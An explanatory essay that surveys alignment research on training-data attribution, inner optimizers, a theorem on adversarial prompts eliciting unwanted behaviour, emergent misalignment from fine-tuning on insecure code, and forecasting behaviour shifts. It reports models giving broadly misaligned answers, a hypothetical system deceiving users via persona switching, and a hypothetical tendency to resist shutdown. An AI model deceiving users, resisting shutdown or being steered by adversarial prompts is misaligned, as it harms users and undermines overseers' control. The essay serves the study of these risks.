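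An accurate method can still get a low score, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. If chance accounts for half of the variance in the results, even a perfect method can't achieve a correlation above about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a method predicts the size of an effect correctly, because the score only measures whether it ranks subsets correctly. For example, when the model is just a mean and half of the data is removed, the true change is always exactly twice the predicted one, yet the correlation is perfect.

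These checks also cover only part of what alignment researchers want to know. The same GPT-2 study tests a causal claim directly by removing the most influential blocks of text and retraining. But each run starts from the pretrained weights, so the study tests attribution to fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. It also measures only average loss on ordinary text, and a method could predict that well while missing the cause of a rare behaviour.

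For pretraining data, even the top-ranked documents may not be relevant. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations did not explicitly check whether high-scoring examples have properties relevant to the behaviour. It also cites findings that the scores largely reflect surface structure and often miss the documents that contain a given fact. The ranking also depends on which score is used. Some researchers divide the influence by the size of the example's gradient so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate. A document with influence 10 and gradient size 100 then ranks below one with influence 2 and gradient size 4.

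Saying that a behaviour came from certain documents means that the model would show it less, or not at all, if it had been trained without them. If influence scores predict the results of retraining poorly, the top-ranked documents are only candidates. Confirming them would require retraining the model without them and comparing the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

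Redundant data is a particular problem because influence functions assume that the effects of individual documents add up. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that both the classical method and its own Bayesian version make this assumption. Suppose that either of two documents is enough to teach a model to resist shutdown. Removing only one changes nothing, so an accurate estimate for each is zero, and so is their sum. But removing both eliminates the behaviour, so a researcher who trusted the scores would wrongly conclude that neither document contributed to it.

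Shapley values avoid this by averaging an example's effect over many subsets of the data, which would give each of the two documents half the credit. They normally require a separate training run for each subset. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) replaces those runs with regression on the pretrained model's tangent kernel, which takes far less compute. The credit is then only as reliable as the kernel approximation. On prompted sentiment tasks like those of Malladi and colleagues, it should be close to what fine-tuning would show. For a behaviour that a model learned in supervised training as extensive as DeepSeek-R1-Distill's, the credit would apply to a kernel regression that bears little resemblance to the trained model.

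## Whether gradient descent in the forward pass would make language models inner optimizers

One worry about language models is that training might leave a model with an objective of its own, which it would pursue in situations the training data never covered. When small transformers turned out to run something like gradient descent on their prompts, some readers took this as evidence that the worry was justified.

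### The argument

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Ordinary training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained model is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

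Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

An inner optimizer's objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so training could produce either objective. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things might navigate skilfully to one of those objects instead of a door.

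Combined with the results on in-context learning, this suggests a short argument:

1. Language models learn in context by gradient descent.
2. Gradient descent is optimization.
3. So language models contain inner optimizers.
4. An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective.
5. So language models may pursue objectives that nobody trained them to pursue.

The first premise is well supported only for small regression models, and the comparisons by Shen and colleagues count against it in language models. But better evidence for it could still emerge, so its implications are worth considering.

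### Models trained to continue a sequence

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task closer to language modeling, predicting the next element of artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each element is a vector, and the next one is produced by multiplying it by a hidden matrix and adding some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so the model can't memorize the matrix.

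Predicting such a sequence is a regression problem. If the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, each number and its successor form a demonstration, which gives (1, 2) and (2, 4) again. The model can fit a linear rule $\Phi$ to these pairs by minimizing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The best fit is $\Phi = 2$, so the next number should be 8.

A single layer of linear attention, given each element together with the one before it, learned to take one gradient step on this loss almost exactly. For deeper models, von Oswald and colleagues propose that most layers prepare the input and only one gradient step follows. The preparation approximates

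$$\left(S S^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t$$

where the columns of $S$ are the earlier inputs and $1/\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. In the example, with no penalty, $SS^{\top}$ is $1 + 4 = 5$, so the input 4 becomes 0.8. One gradient step of size 1 from zero gives $\Phi = 2 + 8 = 10$, and $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the least-squares answer.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a six-layer linear model so highly structured that they could summarize each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and still match the model's performance. But they found it difficult to relate this summary to their proposed algorithm, so they used probes, which are linear readouts trained on a network's activations. The probes recovered both the next element and the prepared input, more accurately in deeper layers and later in the sequence.

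Von Oswald and colleagues found the same pattern in seven-layer transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalization. The first layer copied each element next to its successor, as the theory requires. The prediction error of three-layer and seven-layer models fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This match is good evidence because they had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers.

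The probes are less convincing, because any accurate predictor has to contain its prediction by the last layer, so the probe for the next element would succeed whatever algorithm the network used. The probe for the prepared input is more specific, but it could also succeed if the network used Newton's method, which approximates the same inverse. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that this kind of training leads to one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that the trained transformer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

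Another experiment is relevant to whether an inner objective can differ from the intended one. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary regression demonstrations, with inputs and answers alternating. The models improved with more demonstrations but stayed worse than proper regression, because they paired every element with its successor. For the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 followed by the new input 3, this pairing produces the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) but also the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). Least squares on all four pairs gives a weight of 1.04 and a prediction of 3.12, but the correct answer is 6. Adding a specially trained separator token after each demonstration considerably improved the results.

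This resembles the red doors example on a small scale, although the only harm here is a bad prediction. Fitting all neighbouring pairs was right for every training sequence, and the models kept doing it on the new task, where it was wrong.

### The dispute over the word "optimizer"

Von Oswald and colleagues had already called their regression models mesa-optimizers in 2022. In the later paper they explain that they use the word to emphasize that the model learns the algorithm in training. They describe their result as a "concrete toy model" that needs study outside this controlled setting.

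Two commenters on the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* disagreed about whether the regression results showed that the model was an optimizer in a meaningful sense. davidad considered the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". nostalgebraist replied that calling such a model an optimizer is vacuous unless it can adapt to a change of objective, since any program can be called an optimizer if one chooses a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

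The attention layer's objective is fixed. With demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), one step of size 0.2 on half the mean squared error moves the weight from 0 to 1. A step of the same size on the mean absolute error would move it to 0.3, because that gradient depends on the sign of each error, not its size. No prompt can make the layer take the absolute-error step. Nostalgebraist therefore accepts that the layer implements "gradient descent on squared error", as long as the phrase names one fixed computation and not a general method that the layer applies to squared error.

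In davidad's favour, the 2019 definition doesn't require an objective that can change. A hand-written program that solves least squares by gradient descent would be an optimizer under that definition, even if it could do nothing else. Hubinger and colleagues base their definition on internal structure because even a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

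But the definition does require an explicitly represented objective, and these transformers probably lack one. In the construction, the layer never computes the loss or stores the weight it is supposed to improve. The loss is only implicit in the form of the update. A single gradient step is also a very short search, since it compares no alternatives.

I think davidad's use of the word is defensible for the deeper models, but whether it applies matters little for safety. A two-layer network can compute the least-squares formula directly, without iteration. A deeper network that reaches the same predictions by gradient steps is no more dangerous, although only the deeper one would clearly count as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient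 for this.

### Fitting a prompt is not pursuing a goal

If researchers found a perfect match with gradient descent in a large language model, they would have shown that the model fits a smaller model to the data in its prompt. The large model would be searching over the smaller model's parameters, and its objective would measure how well they explain text already in the prompt.

An objective about the world would lead to different behaviour. For example, a chatbot with the objective of making its future predictions as accurate as possible might steer the conversation towards repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Gradient descent on $L_t$ would never do this, because the sum covers only past elements and treats them as fixed. The procedure doesn't represent the effects of the model's output, so it can't select an output for its consequences.

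The fitted model also disappears with the prompt, because it exists only in the activations. The tendency to fit prompts stays in the weights, but it doesn't give the language model a goal that persists across conversations.

The argument changes the meaning of "objective" partway through. In the step from gradient descent to inner optimizers, the word means any quantity that a computation reduces, such as squared error, but in the conclusion it means something that a model pursues through its actions. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and methods generalize to the real world, and a regression loss on the prompt is not evidence of that kind of generalization.

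The small models do refute the objection that an optimization algorithm is too complicated for training to ever produce in a network's weights. Anyone who dismissed the worry about inner optimizers for that reason should now be more concerned, but the result is much less informative to people who already thought training could find such an algorithm.

Evidence against gradient descent in language models also doesn't refute the conclusion that they are inner optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues made their case for inner optimizers three years before the regression results, and recent versions of the argument don't use those results. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that an inner optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction, because planning an answer may work better than memorizing one for every situation. *Institutional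 AI* (2026), which proposes a governance framework, adds that a search procedure can be much more compact than a table of answers. These arguments have weaknesses too, since they give reasons to expect search but no observations of it. Still, a model could learn from demonstrations by recognizing a familiar task, as in the Bayesian account, and also plan towards a goal elsewhere in the network. It could also search by writing out several plans in its reasoning and choosing among them.

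### Looking for plans and goals directly

Finding a representation of some desired outcome in a language model would be more useful evidence. Researchers would need to show that changing this representation redirects the model's choices across many situations, and that the model compares different ways of reaching the outcome. The claim about misalignment also requires the outcome to diverge from the training objective on new inputs. If a model appeared to pursue a goal but changing every candidate representation left its choices the same, that would count against the argument, though researchers might have missed the relevant representation.

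The clearest example so far is a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network is recurrent and has three layers of 32 channels, where each channel is a grid of activations covering the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. These activations form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it.

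Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these plans. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the network switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases.

The network's inner values also differ from its training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the activations don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. They conclude that inner optimizers with agentic behaviour exist, and contrast their network with transformers that do regression in context. The network is a much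 better example of an inner optimizer than those transformers, because it represents future actions and selects among them. But it learned a single game that can hardly be played without planning, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

The search for inner optimizers in language models has concentrated on planning ahead within a text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also shape the words before it so that they fit. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant".

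Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying those features fivefold made "an" much more likely where a model had got it wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

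Planning over longer distances was rare. The larger models rhymed more than half of the couplets they completed, but even they seldom shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen note that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of "rabbit" influenced the words before it.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can detect information a model doesn't use. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read out information about the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, and more of it in larger models. But replacing the activations there affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. The probes in von Oswald and colleagues' sequence models could be misleading in the same way.

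Other measurements also suggest that planning is mostly short-range. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in a Llama and a Qwen model predict the next few tokens much better than more distant ones, although these predictions improve as the model generates more text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to measure how far ahead a model plans and whether it considers alternative continuations, but describes whether and how planning arises as an open empirical question.

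A planned word is closer to a goal than a regression loss is, because the model chooses earlier words for the sake of a later one. But the target comes from the context and matters only until the model has written it. Single sentences and couplets are too short to show whether a model has a lasting objective. To test for one, researchers would need to change the representation of a desired outcome in a model that acts over many steps, then check whether the model adopts new means of reaching it.

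## Alignment arguments that treat a model as a weighted mix of behaviours or personas

The main premise of the argument about inner optimizers comes from the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. Other safety arguments are based partly on the Bayesian account. They treat a model as a weighted mix of possible behaviours or personas, and assume that evidence in the prompt or the training data shifts weight between them.

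### A theorem about unwanted behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability that a model gives to a text $s$ as

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1 - \alpha) P_+(s)$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. After the prompt $s$, the odds of $P_-$ against $P_+$ are

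$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with $\alpha$ as the prior. A prompt that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ raises the weight of $P_-$, and as that weight approaches 1, the model behaves like $P_-$.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good. The ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The second is that the components remain distinguishable. However much text $P_-$ has already produced, its next sentence must on average add more than $\beta$ to the log-odds in its favour. Some prompt of length

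$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$.

The weight $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about $6.9/\beta$ sentences to the adversarial prompt. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it can't protect a model from adversarial prompts.

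The result extends to some common safeguards. If a system generates $n$ answers and returns the best one, the length of the adversarial prompt grows by $\log n / \beta$, so when the system chooses the best of 100 answers, an adversary needs only 4.6 more units of log evidence. With some further assumptions, a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt increases this length in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to supply more text. Published attacks have drawn unwanted behaviour from many safety-trained models, which fits the theorem but doesn't show that its assumptions hold.

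### What a positive weight assumes

Bayes' rule holds for any language model's own distribution over texts, so applying it here needs no test. If that distribution is a mixture, the weights must change as the theorem requires. It remains open whether a real model's distribution contains a component that meets the two conditions.

A model can misbehave occasionally without containing a component that always misbehaves. Suppose every sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of being abusive, whatever came before. The probability of $n$ abusive sentences in a row is then $0.01^n$. A component that writes only abuse can't have a weight above $0.01^n$, and since this holds for every $n$, its weight must be zero. No prompt makes this model more likely to write abuse, even though abuse always has a positive probability. If the model's context window holds only $n$ sentences, the weight could be as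 high as $0.01^n$, but the prompt that the theorem provides would be too long to fit.

$P_-$ can have weight $\alpha$ only if $P(s) \geq \alpha P_-(s)$ for every text $s$. The model's total log loss on a text can therefore exceed that of $P_-$ by at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, however long the text is. This means that over a long ill-behaved text, the model must learn from context to predict almost as well as the ill-behaved component does. This is a strong assumption about in-context learning, and most of the theorem's conclusion comes from it. The assumption is plausible for a persona that a model can keep up for pages, but not for isolated slips.

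Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted side of a trait such as agreeableness and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. As the prompt accumulated evidence for that behaviour, the chat model's predictions approached the stand-in's. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as their estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ implied.

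The experiment shows that the chat model adapts quickly, but not that the stand-in is a component of it. The initial difference between the two models gives only an upper limit on $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ could be zero. A few sentences also provide little evidence about the texts of unlimited length in the definition.

In the same experiment, $\beta$ was about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the safety-trained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes unwanted behaviour less likely but more distinct, which would partly undo the protection.

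### Fourteen examples or 190

The prompt length needed to make the unwanted component as likely as not depends heavily on how evidence accumulates. Suppose the prior odds of that component are one in a million, and each example in the prompt adds one unit of log evidence in its favour. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so about 14 examples bring the odds to even. If $N$ examples provide only $\sqrt{N}$ units of evidence in total, about $13.8^2$, or 190, examples are needed.

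| Prior odds | Examples needed if evidence grows as $N$ | Examples needed if evidence grows as $\sqrt{N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | 191 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 21 | 430 |

The odds are even at these points. By the theorem's formula, bringing the average score within 0.1 of $\gamma$ requires another 3.7 units, which raises the middle row to 18 and 307.

An appendix by Wolf and colleagues covers the case where the evidence from each new sentence shrinks according to a power law but the total still grows without limit. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this pattern to persona questions with up to 128 demonstrations.

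If a model gradually discounts older examples, however, the total has an upper limit. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with coin flips, the longest effective memory was about 11 flips. At one unit per example, the total for a model with that memory would never reach 13.8 units, so no number of examples would make the odds even. Models evidently retain persona examples better than coin flips, but we cannot assume the same growth for every behaviour.

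If the mixture is only an approximation, the theorem no longer guarantees that some prompt will bring out the behaviour, and its estimate of how long that prompt must be may be badly wrong. Still, a behaviour's rarity in ordinary use is poor evidence that it is hard to bring out. Developers have to measure how fast the behaviour becomes more likely as the prompt supplies evidence for it. If its likelihood grows slowly, limiting prompt length could help, as Wolf and colleagues suggest. The theorem also concerns a single model with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out protection by a separate monitor that blocks harmful answers.

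### Training as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to training. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and that post-training, which then turns the model into an AI assistant, selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training on it gives more weight to personas that would probably have given the trained answer, and less to the others.

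The premise that a model is a weighted mix of behaviours or personas comes from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with a persona as the hidden concept. But Xie and colleagues' theorem is about evidence in a prompt, not changes to the weights, which is what post-training makes. Models can generalize quite differently from the same information depending on whether they get it through fine-tuning or in a prompt, so evidence that they update on their prompts doesn't show that training works the same way.

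The main evidence comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who inserts vulnerabilities without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is being helpful.

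Other examples are harmless. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Another model, trained on documents saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, answered in German when told to play Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Some evidence from inside models also fits this view. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature (a direction in the activations) in GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They could control emergent misalignment by strengthening or weakening it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became stronger during harmful fine-tuning in four open models.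 Steering with a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

### Evidence or by-product

Broad misbehaviour could also be a side effect of the weight changes that help with a narrow task, without any inference about a character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the two explanations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

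Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result can't show that this behaviour normally spreads into broad misalignment through a persona.

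Another of Nadaf's results favours the evidence account more clearly. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than would be expected from the by-product explanation. This fits the evidence account because a character who gives bad advice on four subjects is probably bad in general, whereas one who gives bad advice on a single subject might have a quirk limited to that subject.

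The comparison between insecure and educational code was less favourable to the persona account. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is the opposite of the order the account predicts. These percentages are small and come from one model, but they show that the effect Betley and colleagues found doesn't always appear.

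### Why training is not literally Bayesian updating

The qualitative claim is that training makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the trained answers. The stronger, literal claim is that each example multiplies a persona's weight by the probability that this persona would give the example's answer. Marks and colleagues discuss the literal claim as the view that fine-tuning is conditioning, and judge it "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence".

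Treating a model as a weighted mix of personas can predict more misalignment than experiments find. Suppose a malicious persona starts with a weight of 0.1% and a well-meaning one has the rest. The malicious persona writes insecure code 50% of the time, and the well-meaning one 1% of the time. Each training example of insecure code multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 50, so its weight is 71% after two examples and almost 100% after 6,000. Yet Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

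Adding a persona that sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant can rescue the literal version. This persona predicts the training data as well as the broadly malicious one does, so no amount of insecure code changes the ratio between them. If the narrow saboteur was 15 times as probable before training, it still is afterwards, and the broad persona ends with a weight of about 6%. Bad data from several subjects would favour the broad persona over the narrow saboteur, in line with Nadaf's result. But one could choose a prior to fit any other percentage just as well.

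Evidence from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues' *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) is harder to accommodate. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects. They converted each rate to a probit, a scale in standard deviations of a normal distribution on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. When the probit for another subject was plotted against the probit for the trained subject, the points lay close to a straight line, and mostly the same line for every model. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved the models along the line.

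Training only some of the layers changed the slope of the line. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 after training the bottom three layers and 0.37 after training the top three. Suppose the unsafe rate is 50% on medical questions and 16% on do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 36% with the first slope but only 26% with the second. The training data provide the same evidence about the character in both cases, so the choice of layers would not matter in a literal Bayesian update. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, so how a trait spreads also depends on which trait it is.

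Harmful training may damage the model's ability to portray personas as well as change which one it selects. If training only reweighted the personas and left them intact, the model should still play an assigned character as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four large families answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 assigned characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became much less consistent, though secure code caused most of this effect too.

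The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents related to the misaligned features didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that a document by someone else isn't evidence about the Assistant, but then the theory needs a rule for deciding in advance which texts count as evidence about whom.

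The Bayesian description fits better within a prompt. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model predicting text from the Assistant at first assigns low probability to text written in another role, then higher probability as evidence for that role accumulates. This qualitatively matches Bayesian updating, but the model's parameters don't change during the test.

### How much personas explain

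Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character could explain everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the language model only simulates characters, and every goal belongs to one of them. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them.

Between these extremes, a simple mechanism for switching personas could produce behaviour that no persona intends. In one of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character is lying, and an audit for dishonest personas would find none.

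Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that counts against the idea that an assistant only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had the model continue the message from just before the result. It produced the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50%. A coin has no character to simulate, and the model was continuing the user's text rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but they consider several explanations possible.

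More post-training could make the theory less accurate. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in networks never trained on human text, such as those that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect larger training runs to offer more opportunities for this, although they did not notice personas becoming less useful during 2025 for predicting assistants' behaviour.

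Critics also object that the theory explains surprising results too easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had left models friendly, defenders could have said that it selected a careless but well-meaning persona. Defenders reply that the training examples include vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which looks deliberate, and that the theory could not easily have explained the opposite result with bird names. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than either argument.

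Even if training only loosely resembles Bayesian updating, the theory still helps developers decide what to test. They can ask what kind of person would write their training examples, then check whether the model does other things such a person would do. They can also change the context so that an example is no longer evidence of bad character, as with the security course. But the theory doesn't predict how common the side effects will be, and a system may be untrustworthy even if its Assistant persona is trustworthy.

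### Forecasting sudden changes

Bigelow and colleagues present their formula as a way to predict the point at which a long prompt suddenly changes a model's behaviour. If the log-odds rise predictably, measurements on short prompts could give warning of such changes on longer ones. The argument therefore depends more on evidence growing in a regular way than on Bayes' rule itself.

A forecast has to extrapolate that law, which is harder than fitting it. Even a small error in the rate of growth can move the crossover a long way, especially for rare behaviours. The table shows the number of examples needed to reach even odds when the total evidence equals a power of $N$:

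| Total evidence | Starting log-odds of −4 | Starting log-odds of −13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $N^{0.6}$ | 10 | 80 |
| $N^{0.5}$ | 16 | 191 |
| $N^{0.4}$ | 32 | 710 |

An uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent therefore leaves a range of 80 to 710 examples for a behaviour that starts at odds of one in a million. A useful forecast would need to state this range. The published tests don't show how wide it should be, because Bigelow and colleagues tested predictions on held-out steering strengths but never on held-out prompt lengths.

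Yes-or-no questions also make measurement unusually easy, because the experimenter can read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, even if it is one in a million. Most dangerous behaviour takes many words or actions, so researchers have to generate whole responses and judge them. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a test with 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing it. This makes the early part of the curve, which the warning depends on, the hardest to measure.

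The messages in a real conversation also vary in how informative they are, and they can point in different directions. A forecaster would need to score how much evidence each message provides for or against the behaviour before seeing how the model responds. For an AI agent, the results of its own actions are also part of the evidence.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose a formula to predict this shift without Bayes' rule. It uses dot products to compare the average activation for the conversation so far with the averages for sample phrases of desirable and undesirable content. If the conversation is closer to the undesirable phrases, the formula predicts an immediate shift. Otherwise, it may predict a later shift or none. It correctly distinguished immediate from delayed shifts in 19 of 21 cases.

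Those 21 cases combine only three prompts, such as "Is the Earth flat?", with seven models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The 19 successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because similar models given the same prompt are not independent tests. The forecaster must also know beforehand what the undesirable answer would look like.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the best predictor of whether the next message would be undesirable, while conversation length had almost no effect. This result fits their formula, but it also fits a Bayesian account in which evidence accumulates. It could also arise if some people's conversations were more troubled throughout.

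Forecasts for a new model are harder still. Mukherjee and colleagues tested such forecasts for the spread of a persona after fine-tuning, using free-form answers, by fitting their line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. For spread from extreme sports to medical advice, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A forecaster would have had no reason to expect this difference without some measurements on OLMo itself.

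Models can also change abruptly as developers make them larger or train them longer. Barez and colleagues warn that such transitions undermine forecasts of what a model will develop, and that scaling laws fitted to smaller models are of limited use for understanding larger ones. A crossover formula for prompts doesn't predict these changes, because its parameters describe one finished model.

A convincing test would fit the formula only to prompts too short to bring out the behaviour, and publish the predicted crossover with an error range. It would then check the prediction on longer prompts with free-form responses, using models and behaviours that played no part in developing the formula. It should also report false alarms and missed changes, because a correlation across many easy cases is weak evidence about either.

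The log-odds are worth tracking even without reliable crossover points. Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in 1% of responses after 10 examples and 3% after 20. If the log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples, the behaviour reaches 50% after about 51 examples. If they rise linearly with the square root of that number, it reaches 50% after about 73. Two measurements can't show which assumption is right, but under either one, a safety test that stopped at 20 examples would be falsely reassuring.
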